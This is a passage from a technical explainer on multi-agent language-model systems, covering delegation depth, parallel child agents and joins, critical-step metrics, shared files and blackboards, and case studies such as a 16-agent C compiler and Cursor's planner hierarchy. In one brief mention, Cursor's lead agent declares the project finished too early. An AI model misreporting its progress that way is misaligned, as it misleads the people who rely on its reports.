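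Untrained models are also bad at deciding when to stop delegating. The standard prompt for GPT-5 at depth 1 strongly encourages the root to call other models as much as possible. This makes sense for a root that has to process millions of tokens, but a child given similar advice and a short passage may divide work that it could finish in one reply. When Zhang and colleagues added sample runs to the prompt, GPT-5's first attempt at dividing an OOLONG task and its final score both improved, even when the samples came from unrelated tasks.

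Training can supply what these models lack. The satisfiability model was trained on thousands of calls in which the correct action was to return immediately because a condition had failed. It also used the same short format at every level, so a child's task resembled the training data at least as closely as the root's did. Gandhi and colleagues, who trained agents at every level of the tree, also got good results beyond depth 1.

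A later experiment suggests another reason why trained recursion holds up on longer problems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either in a single transcript or with a separate context for each call. With enough data, both versions were almost perfect on problems like those in training. On problems whose transcripts were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive version got 99.6% right and the single-transcript version got 14.2%.

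The researchers then added a shortcut to the training problems by making a value returned by a deeply nested call always equal the final answer. A model that saw the whole transcript could copy this value instead of calculating. When they removed this match in the test, the single-transcript model gave the copied value in 92.7% of cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The recursive model, which could not see the value in the context where it needed the answer, was right in 87.3%.

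A model that learns to solve a subproblem without seeing the rest of the problem can also solve it within a larger problem, but only if the subproblem resembles those in training. On problems more than five times as long as those in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%, as some individual contexts also became longer than any it had seen. These results come from tiny models working on artificial expressions, whereas a child agent researching a new question almost always faces an unfamiliar subproblem.

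### Depth and the shape of the task

A large collection of similar documents rarely needs more than one or two levels of delegation. A parent with 150,000 tokens of context available for reports can read 100 reports of 1,500 tokens each. One level then covers 100 documents, two levels cover 10,000 and three cover a million. If the parent's code combines the answers, as in a recursive language model, one level can cover thousands. Each unnecessary level adds another report that could omit a fact.

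Other tasks are naturally nested. To craft an item in Gandhi and colleagues' game, an agent may first need another item, which needs others in turn, and a child agent can make each one. Their trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep in the game, but mostly used one level for long transcripts and about three or four for web research.

If each question depends on the answer to the previous one, a parent can start one child after another and stay at depth 1, however long the chain. It needs a deeper tree only when a step turns out to be a large task itself, or when the parent's context fills up and it hands the remaining work to a successor.

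Backtracking needs one level of delegation for each open decision, but a language model may not be the best tool for it. The conventional program that produced the satisfiability training data solves those puzzles exactly, so an agent that can run code would do better to translate the conditions into code and run a solver. Deep recursion makes more sense when only a model can judge whether a branch has failed, as when a programmer's first fix turns out to conflict with the documentation.

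## Running child agents in parallel

Delegation keeps text out of the parent's context even if only one child works at a time. Starting several children at once, called fan-out, can also shorten the wait for an answer. How much time it saves depends on which parts of the task must run in order and on how the parent collects the reports, a step called the join.

### Work and critical path

The total work W of a task is the time all its parts would take one after another. The critical path L is the longest chain of parts in which each part needs the result of the one before. If p agents can work at once, the running time T has a lower bound:

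T ≥ max(L, W/p)

In one minute, p agents can finish at most p minutes of work, so T cannot be less than W/p. T also cannot be less than L, because the parts of a chain must run one after another.

Suppose a parent plans for 10 minutes, delegates 12 independent subtasks of 5 minutes each, and then spends 15 minutes integrating the results. A single agent would need W = 10 + 12 × 5 + 15 = 85 minutes. The critical path consists of the planning, any one subtask and the integration, so L = 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 minutes. With 12 children, W/p is only about 7 minutes, but the run takes 30 minutes, which is 2.8 times as fast as a single agent. Dividing the subtasks further would help little, since planning and integration alone take 25 minutes.

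With only four children at a time, the subtasks take three rounds and the run takes 40 minutes. If no agent sits idle while a subtask is ready to start, then at every moment either all p agents are busy or the remaining critical path is getting shorter. This gives the upper bound T ≤ L + (W − L)/p, which is about 44 minutes for four children.

These figures assume that all the subtasks take the same time. If one child needs 12 minutes instead of 5, the critical path becomes 10 + 12 + 15 = 37 minutes, and the other eleven children finish 7 minutes before the parent can continue. A slow child becomes more likely as the batch grows. If each child has an independent 5% chance of being slow, the chance of at least one slow child is 46% in a batch of 12 and over 99% in a batch of 100.

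### Reading the same material twelve times

A child with an empty context has to read any background it needs, even if its siblings are reading the same files. If the 12 children each read the same 40,000 tokens of code and specifications, they read 480,000 tokens in total. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, the first reading costs $3.84, compared with $0.32 for a single agent.

Reusing stored text can reduce this cost. In Claude Code's workflows, children with the same model, tools and other settings can reuse the opening part of each other's contexts. When several start together, the harness holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so that the others can use what it stored. The shared opening consists of the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so files that the children open later, after reading different briefs, still cost the full price for each child. If all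 40,000 tokens were in the shared opening, the 12 readings would cost about $0.41.

Repeated reading also makes the speed-up smaller than it looks. Suppose 2 of each child's 5 minutes are spent reading the shared material. A single agent would read it only once, so the subtasks would take it 2 + 12 × 3 = 38 minutes and the whole run would take 63 minutes instead of 85. The parallel run still takes 30 minutes, so it is 2.1 times as fast.

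### Three ways to join

The simplest join waits for the whole batch, as `gather` did in the earlier Python example. The parent loses nothing by waiting if it has to rank the results or check them for contradictions, because it needs every report to do that. In other cases, the slowest child delays everything, and a child that never finishes can block the parent until a time limit ends the wait.

A parent can also integrate each report as it arrives. Suppose the 15 minutes of integration consist of 1 minute for each child's result and 3 minutes of final tests. In the run with one slow child, eleven reports arrive at minute 15, and the parent has integrated them by minute 26. The slow child's report arrived at minute 22, so the parent can integrate it next and finish the tests at minute 30. The slow child therefore adds no delay, whereas waiting for the whole batch took 37 minutes. However,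 the parent needs more turns and rereads its context on each one, and a late report may contradict something the parent has already integrated.

The third way is to start the children in the background and check on them now and then, which is called polling. The parent can do its own part of the task in the meantime. Each check uses a turn, but checking less often leaves finished reports unread for longer. Many harnesses avoid this by delivering a background child's report automatically, so the parent polls only to check an unfinished child's progress.

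### Joins in Kimi Code, Codex and Claude Code

Kimi Code offers all three. Its `Agent` tool normally makes the parent wait for the child. If the parent asks for a background run, the tool immediately returns an identifier, and the harness later delivers the child's report as a message. Moonshot AI notes that this removes the need to poll. The parent can still call `TaskOutput` to see the child's output so far, or `WaitFor` to pause until any background task finishes, for up to 90 seconds per call.

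For large batches, the model can use `AgentSwarm`, which starts up to 128 children from one template. According to Kimi's *Built-in Tools*, it waits for all the children and returns one combined report. The model cannot call another tool in the same response, so it does nothing else until the batch ends. By default, the harness stops any child still running after two hours and marks it as failed. Users can change this limit in the settings, but the model cannot set it in the tool call.

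In the May 2026 version that OpenAI documented, Codex waited for all the requested results before giving a combined answer. Its experimental spreadsheet tool also waited for the full batch, with a default limit of 30 minutes per child. A newer version gives each agent a mailbox, or queue of messages. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a blog post about the source code, explains that `spawn_agent` starts a child and lets the parent keep working. The parent can later call `wait_agent` to pause until a message or change of status arrives, or `interrupt_agent` to stop a child. It can also add a message to a child's mailbox without starting a new turn, or send a follow-up task that wakes an idle child.

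Claude Code can start children one at a time, but for large jobs its model writes a JavaScript program called a dynamic workflow. In it, `parallel()` starts a set of children and waits for all of them, and `pipeline()` starts one child for each item in a list. The harness runs the program in the background, so the user can keep working in the main session. By default, a workflow runs at most 16 children at once. At that limit, 200 subtasks of 5 minutes each would run in 13 rounds and take 65 minutes, slightly longer than the W/p of 62.5 minutes.

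Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* also describes a safeguard against children that hang. If a child produces no output for long enough, the harness restarts it from the same brief, up to five times. If the last attempt also hangs, `parallel()` returns an empty value for that child and the program continues. The safeguard does not help with slow children, because the harness restarts only those that have gone silent. A restarted child loses its earlier transcript and may have to repeat most of its work.

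### Twenty children and a 40-minute limit

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run that failed because of its join. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, from its documentation and a working copy of the program. The root agent tried out the original, then wrote the code that all the commands would share: a reader for sequence files, a dispatcher that passes each command to the right function, and a build script.

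After 17.5 minutes, the root divided 22 commands among 20 children in a single `AgentSwarm` call. Each child was assigned its own source files to write, received a description of the shared interface, and had to compare its results with the original program. All 20 started within 11 seconds. That matches the tool's default schedule, which starts five children immediately and another every 0.7 seconds, so the twentieth starts after 10.5 seconds.

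The division was sensible, and 22.5 minutes remained. But the root assumed that each child had two hours, the tool's default limit, and waited for the whole batch. Two children finished, at minutes 22.3 and 26.7, but the root's model could not receive their results because the tool returns nothing until every child has stopped. The root made no more tool calls. Time ran out at minute 40, and the other 18 children stopped without reporting, although five had already written source files.

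The program built successfully, but some of its commands were missing, and the root never integrated or tested the parts together. The child responsible for `seq`, which transforms sequences, never wrote its code, so a test that called the command got "unrecognized command". The program passed 92 of 440 tests (21%). This was still far above Kimi Code's average of 1.7% on this benchmark when it could delegate, so the shared code and the finished commands were useful.

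Taking each report as it arrived would have helped only partly, since just two children reported in time. The root needed a join with a deadline, ending when all the children had reported or at minute 30, whichever came first. It could then have looked at the source files on disk, written `seq` or another missing command itself, and tested the combined program. It probably would not have completed all 22 commands, because the children were working so slowly. Kimi Code's background calls would have allowed such a join, since `WaitFor` returns control at least every 90 seconds. Setting a 12-minute limit per child would also have ended the batch at about minute 30.

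### When coding agents delegate, and how long their children overlap

The seqtk run was one of 1,062 in which Li and colleagues let coding agents delegate. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on the same 354 programming tasks from five benchmarks, once with delegation and once without. The table shows when the child agents worked. The first and last rows give medians for runs that had children, and the second covers all runs, counting those without overlap as zero.

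| Timing | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First child starts, as % of the run | 4.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Two or more children active, as % of the run (median) | 23.9 | 52.7 | 15.6 |
| Runs that had children but no overlap between them (%) | 24.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Last child ends, as % of the run | 83.3 | 100.0 | 93.6 |

The different interfaces explain much of this. Codex can start one child from one brief and plan the rest later, so it delegates almost immediately. In Claude Code and Kimi Code, the model usually plans a whole workflow or batch first. Claude Code's programs also tend to add reviewing agents in later stages, which keeps children active until the end. The overlap figures understate the parallel work in Codex because they exclude time when the parent works alongside a single child.

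Overlap rarely saved time. Mean running time was longer with delegation in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Codex took between 0.5 and 1.5 minutes longer per task, depending on the benchmark. Claude Code had by far the most overlap and the largest slowdown on three of the five benchmarks. On the longest tasks, its mean rose from 74.8 to 91.5 minutes. The only exception was Kimi Code on the benchmark that includes seqtk, where the mean was 39.9 minutes with delegation and 40.1 without. That hardly counts as a saving, because most runs of both kinds probably reached the time limit.

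The bound from the beginning of this section helps explain how more parallel work can take longer. It assumes that the work W stays the same for any number of workers, but delegation changed the work. The children reread code, investigated more and checked each other's results, and total token use rose to between 1.4 and 3.3 times the level without delegation. A child that spends ten minutes on a check that a single agent would have skipped adds overlap, and it lengthens the run if the parent waits.

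In 366 cases, a product solved the same task both with and without delegation. The run with delegation was faster in 102 of these cases (28%), and at least 20% faster in 46. Each comparison uses only one run of each kind, so some of these differences are surely due to chance. In one of the clearer cases, Kimi Code rebuilt a text-extraction library called justext in 468 seconds with delegation and 734 without. The parent wrote the main algorithm, which was on the critical path, and delegated only work that could be done at the same time, with eight children preparing the accompanying files and checks. Both versions passed every test.

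### Counting critical steps

Minutes are an awkward measure for comparing agents, because they also depend on the speed of the servers and tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on the model of that name, counts critical steps instead. It treats a run as a series of stages. At each stage t, the root either uses a tool or starts a group of children and waits for them:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

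S_main(t) is the number of steps the root takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number child i takes. Each group of children adds only the steps of the child that takes the most, and a stage without children adds only the root's steps.

Suppose a root agent takes 4 steps to plan, 1 to start 12 children, and 6 to combine their results, and each child takes 10 steps. The run has 4 + 1 + 120 + 6 = 131 steps in total but only 4 + (1 + 10) + 6 = 21 critical steps. If one child instead takes 32 of the 120 steps and the others take 8 each, the run has 43 critical steps. Starting more children does not lower the number of critical steps unless it shortens the longest branch.

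Moonshot AI limited critical steps rather than total steps when it trained and tested the model, so that the model would benefit from dividing work evenly but not from merely starting many agents. The measure counts reading a file and running a ten-minute test as one step each. It also leaves out the time children spend waiting for a free place, although W/p can determine the running time of a large batch. The formula assumes that the root waits for every group to finish, so it does not describe a parent that works alongside its children. Because the measure ignores total work, two runs with the same number of critical steps can differ greatly in cost.

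The reported savings come from WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many separate pieces of information from the web. K2.5 with parallel child agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the same model working alone. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the time with child agents grew from 0.6 to 1.6 times that value. The report calls the time with child agents "near-constant", though it grew to more than 2.5 times its initial level.

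These figures may not refer to minutes. The technical report describes them as execution time, but Kimi's announcement of the model gives the same range, 3 to 4.5, as a reduction in critical steps. If the figures are step counts, the saving in minutes could be smaller, for instance because 50 child agents compete for the same servers. The announcement also reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests, but that passage doesn't specify the tasks.

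A saving of this size is plausible for searches, which need little planning and whose results often go straight into a table. Gandhi and colleagues also found that trained recursive agents ran up to 2.5 times faster on tasks with independent parts. Programming tasks usually have a longer critical path, because someone has to write the shared code before the children start and test the whole program after they finish. Another difference is that Moonshot AI measured the time to reach a fixed score, while Li and colleagues measured the whole run, including any extra checking by the children.

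## Shared files, notes and message boards

A shared store is a place that several agents can read and write and that outlasts each of them, such as a folder of notes, a code repository, a database or a message board. In the seqtk run, for example, five of the children that never reported had already written source files. Another agent could have opened those files without a report from the children.

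Without a shared store, a child's findings can reach other agents only through its parent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the child checking security finds a flaw in the login system. The finding matters to the child checking the architecture, which learns of it only if the parent notices the connection and passes it on. Important details are often lost after several such handovers. With a shared store, the child checking the architecture can read the finding as soon as the other child writes it down.

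Passing text through the parent is also expensive. Suppose a child produces 30,000 tokens of findings that five other children need. To copy the findings into their briefs, the parent reads them once and writes them five times. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, this costs $0.24 for reading and $6.00 for writing, and it adds 180,000 tokens to the parent's context. If the child saves the findings in a file, the parent only has to write the file's name in each brief. Either way, it costs another $1.20 in total for the five children to read the findings.

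### Notes, plans and output files

The simplest store is a text file that every agent knows by name. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which every new session started with an empty context, so the agents were instructed to keep progress files up to date for the next session. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of what it had tried and what remained to do.

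Notes go out of date. If one agent writes "the parser fails on nested comments" and another repairs the parser, the note stays in the file until someone removes it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had its agents frequently rewrite their scratchpad instead of appending to it. Rewriting removes old statements, but it can also delete a fact that matters later, as compaction can. Nothing in a plain text file shows whether a note is true, so a careful reader has to check it against the code or the tests.

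Agents can also save long results as files and pass on only a reference. Lossless Context Management does this automatically for files above a limit, by default 25,000 tokens. The harness gives the model an identifier, the file's path and a short description. The description lists a table's columns or a program's functions, or summarizes ordinary text. The identifier survives compaction, so an agent can still reopen the file afterwards. The harness does not copy the file, because logs and datasets can reach tens of gigabytes. The path leads to the file's current contents, but the description may be out of date because it was written when the harness first processed the file. JAZ's successors also receive their history by reference, but that history is held in the computer's memory.

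### The full record in Lossless Context Management

Unlike ordinary compaction, Lossless Context Management keeps an agent's history as well as the summary. The harness writes every user message, model response and tool result into a database, word for word, and never changes them. The model sees recent messages in full and summaries of older ones, and each summary carries the identifiers of what it covers. When the summaries take up too much space, the harness summarizes several of them together. After 214 messages, the model's context might look like this:

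```
summary D
├── summary A: messages 1 to 60
└── summary B: messages 61 to 130
summary C: messages 131 to 190
messages 191 to 214, in full
```

The model sees only the text of D and C and the last 24 messages. Everything else stays in the database.

The harness starts summarizing in the background when the context passes a soft limit, and it makes the agent wait only at a higher, hard limit. If the model's summary is longer than the original, the harness asks for bullet points at half the intended length. If that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model.

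Suppose the user now asks why the agent rejected a software library early on. The agent can search the whole record for the library's name with `lcm_grep`, which groups the matches by the summary that covers them. It can look up the text and size of summary A with `lcm_describe`. Only child agents can use `lcm_expand`, which returns the original 60 messages, because the result may be very long. The root agent therefore starts a child, which reads the old messages in its own context and reports the reason.

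Ehrlich and Blackman explain why they did not rely on search alone. As in JAZ, a text search requires the agent to know the right words, so it does not help with a question like "What have we decided about the architecture?" A search by meaning can handle that question, but it returns fragments without the surrounding conversation. The summaries give an overview, and the agent can use their identifiers to find the full discussion.

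No agent can corrupt this record, but the record preserves mistakes along with everything else. If an agent drew a wrong conclusion in message 40 and corrected it in message 90, a search may return both, and the agent has to notice which came later. Ehrlich and Blackman use "lossless" to mean only that the agent can recover the original, not that it will look for it.

The database also tracks batch work. It marks each item as pending, running, completed or failed, and workers lock the items they claim so that no two process the same one.

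Ehrlich and Blackman compared their agent Volt with Claude Code on OOLONG questions. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and could use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for simple subtasks. The table shows how many more points each scored than Opus 4.6 alone.

| Input length (tokens) | Volt | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| 16,000 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 256,000 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| 512,000 | 42.4 | 29.8 |
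| 1 million | 51.3 | 47.0 |
| Average over all lengths tested | 29.2 | 24.7 |

Volt led at every length from 32,000 tokens upward, averaging 74.8 against Claude Code's 70.3. These figures exclude questions where a model recognized the public dataset and recalled the labels instead of working them out. With those questions included, the averages were 74.3 and 72.0, so about half of Volt's lead depends on the exclusion. Excluding them seems right, but it makes the size of the lead less certain.

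The scores also provide little evidence about whether the record itself helps, because Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's lead to its separate model calls for each item, which do not require finding old messages. JAZ's results on distant recall are better evidence that a full, searchable history helps.

### From blackboards to message boards

The idea of programs that cooperate through a common store comes from speech recognition in the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that recognized syllables, words or phrases. Each one waited until something it could use appeared in a shared database, the blackboard, and then added its own hypotheses, without calling the other programs. If the speaker might have said either "tell" or "till", both words could be on the blackboard,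 each with a credibility rating that rose if the word fitted well with its neighbours. Hearsay-II treated every entry as a guess, so it didn't need to keep false ones off the blackboard. It interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built a blackboard system with language models. It answers questions from a large collection of data files without knowing in advance which files matter. The harness divides the files among children, which study their share before any question arrives. The parent then posts a request on the blackboard without addressing it to a particular child, and each child decides whether it can help. In one run, three of eight children replied, and their replies covered all the files the parent needed. Children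 write their replies on a separate board that only the parent reads, so they cannot influence each other.

The comparison system had the same child agents, but the parent agent chose one by name and gave it a task. The table shows average scores, in percent, over three benchmarks.

| Model | Parent assigns tasks | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 16.5 |
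| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much per question and took about the same time. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 8.5% to 18.0% on astronomy questions, where the collection held 1,556 files.

Salemi and colleagues credit the improvement to children judging for themselves whether they can contribute. The parent's limit of ten actions per question is a simpler explanation for at least part of it, because one post reached every child, whereas the comparison system called its children one after another. An ordinary parent could get much of the same benefit by sending one brief to all its children at once.

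On most message boards, agents can read each other's entries, so a false one can mislead the whole group. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, assign agents to deal with this. A critic points out errors, and a cleaner deletes useless or repeated messages. A conflict-resolver looks for contradictions and has the agents responsible discuss them in a private area, after which each writes a new message. On six sets of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, the system averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.1% for the better of its two models reasoning step by step alone. Short questions like these make little use of a shared board, so the small gain is weak evidence of how the system would perform on projects that last for days.

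Message boards also have a failure of their own, which Anthropic calls a reactive loop. One agent posts a finding, another replies, the first responds to the reply, and both keep using tokens without getting closer to an answer. Locks and version numbers do not help. Anthropic recommends a time limit, a rule that ends work after a certain number of rounds without new findings, or an agent that decides when the board contains a good enough answer.

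### When two agents write to the same file

Two agents can destroy each other's work even if both behave sensibly. Suppose B1 and B2, the children checking the sales records, keep their findings in one file:

```
10:00  B1 reads notes.md
10:01  B2 reads notes.md
10:04  B1 saves what it read, plus "Web shop records are clean"
10:05  B2 saves what it read, plus "Store 14 appears twice"
```

At 10:05 B1's finding disappears, because B2 started from a copy that did not contain it. Developers have several remedies:

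- Each file has one owner. B1 writes only to `web.md` and B2 only to `stores.md`, and neither has to wait. The children in the seqtk run worked this way. It is awkward when a change affects many files, such as renaming a function that the whole program uses.
- An agent locks the file before reading it and releases the lock after writing. This is safe if every agent follows the rule, but the others have to wait, and an agent that crashes may leave the file locked.
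- The harness checks versions. At 10:05 it would notice that the file had changed since B2 read it, refuse to save, and make B2 read it again. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control.
- Each agent works on its own copy of the project, and a program such as Git merges the changes later. Git can combine edits to different parts of a file, but an agent has to decide what to do if two edits change the same lines.

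Merging can also break a program without causing a conflict. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, Git may combine the changes without reporting a conflict, and the program then fails. Usually only a test or a compiler will find the error.

The developers of Hearsay-II had to solve similar problems. Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, describe locks for single entries and for whole regions of the blackboard. But a program often could not predict which entries it would need, and locking a large region made other programs wait. Locking itself also took time. In their measurements, reading one field took an average of 0.31 milliseconds without locks and 2.03 milliseconds with them.

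Their alternative let a program tag the entries its reasoning depended on and keep working. If another program changed a tagged entry, the system sent a warning, and the first program checked for warnings before it wrote anything. This can reveal a problem that a version check on one file would miss. Suppose an agent reads in a plan that all dates are in American format and writes code accordingly, while another agent corrects the plan. The code file has not changed, so a version check on it finds nothing wrong, but a tag on the line in the plan would have alerted the first agent.

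### A C compiler by 16 agents

In Carlini's project, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into machine instructions, over two weeks. No parent agent divided the work, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and the project also used locks. When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context.

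To claim a task, an agent added a small lock file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the common repository and deleted its lock file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because they all kept fixing the same bug, as in the UT Austin slides described earlier.

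Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. A script used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the script could move more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so finding them required a further search for pairs.

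The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early phase of booting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces run slower than GCC's even when GCC does no optimization. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that broke existing features. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

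The project used nearly 2,000 sessions and about 2 billion input tokens, or about a million per session, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini does not report a run with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the other 15 contributed. The project shows that agents can build something large together without talking to each other, provided they have good tests for finding what still needs work.

### Cursor's move from locks to planners

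Cursor had much less success with locks when it had agents build a web browser. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first group of agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, which listed what each agent was doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

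If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of its working time, the group can work no faster than 1/f agents that never wait. If the group worked only as fast as two or three such agents, each agent would be holding the lock for a third to a half of its time. The compiler agents avoided this bottleneck because each task had its own lock, so an agent that kept a lock too long blocked only that task and not every other agent, as it did at Cursor.

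Cursor then tried version checks, which reduced the waiting. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a large part of the browser. Lin concluded that the group needed a hierarchy, and it took several attempts to find one that worked:

1. A planner wrote the plan, a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round was as slow as its slowest worker.
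2. The lead agent took over the planning and worked continuously. It had too many duties at once, and began to pause for no reason, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early.
3. A root planner divided the project and wrote no code. It could start further planners for parts of the project, and they could do the same. Workers each took one task and completed it in their own copy of the code.

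Cursor kept the last design, in which workers have no information about each other. When a worker finishes, it puts its code in the shared repository and sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and unexpected findings.

Two further changes sped up work in the shared repository. Cursor had added an agent to check and merge everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Before that, one small mistake in shared code could halt the whole project while many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. With a small, steady number of errors allowed, the system reached about 1,000 changes an hour and ran for a week. Lin suggests having an agent regularly repair a separate copy for release.

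During these attempts, Cursor changed its models and prompts as well as the hierarchy, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the harness. The account is useful for its list of failures, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from adding planners.

### Teams building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes a more controlled comparison of ways to organize a team. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Some teams were told only to work together, others had prescribed roles, and others had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work.

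The choice made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. This suggests that a hierarchy in the prompt alone is not enough. It doesn't contradict Lin's experience, since telling one agent to act as CEO is a weaker measure than building a harness around planners and workers.

The models differed in how they used the repository. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes) ended up in the common code. It also measured code sharing, which for one agent and one file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The average over files gives more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

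Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both completed few. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a moderate amount of shared code.

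### A forum for finding software flaws

Searching for security flaws suits a shared store better, because agents can learn from each other without depending on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

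With Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens, about 10 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws and generated 6.5 million tokens, about 3 per million. However, roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories that Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token.

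Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaws, and Anthropic expects such cooperation to outperform independent work in future. The experiment does not yet show this, because the agents with the forum could also choose where to search. A fairer test would let 45 agents choose where to search but give them no forum.

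### Facts that never reach the group

A forum helps only if agents write down what matters and others take it seriously. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew some facts that the others did not, and together these showed which option was better.

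A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups using the other models were right in only 17 to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. Human groups often fail in the same way, either never mentioning the decisive fact or dropping it once everyone seems to agree. Having every agent write down all its facts before any agent states a preference might help.

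Agents can also be too trusting. In another test, an agent made a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the lies by comparing them, but Anthropic had not told it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on route choices fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. False entries in a shared store pose the same problem. However, telling agents to be more sceptical could make them more likely to dismiss the one member of a group who knows the decisive fact.

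### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) `mvp-game-loop`. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

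The same tendency can overwhelm a shared resource. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The tendency also weakens peer review on a forum, since a reviewer running the same model as the author may well make the same mistake.

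Giving each agent a number to use in its file and branch names would prevent the simplest collisions. The harness can also make identical agents do different work by giving them different material. Carlini's quick test, for example, ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the files.

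## Training models to delegate

A harness's prompts and tools can shape how agents divide their work, and so can giving each agent different material, as Carlini did with the compiler tests. But the parent's model still decides when to delegate and what to write in the brief. Developers can train a model to make these decisions better, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

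### Which agent earned the reward

In a tree of agents, the score for the final answer does not show how much each agent contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose that in the sales example B2 finds the duplicate sales, but A overlooks the change to the import and the root repairs the wrong code. The run scores 0, and if every agent receives that score, training makes B2's careful search less likely. In another run the root might succeed despite a child that searched aimlessly, and training would then make aimless searching more likely. These errors tend to cancel out over enough runs, but a tree with more agents needs more runs.

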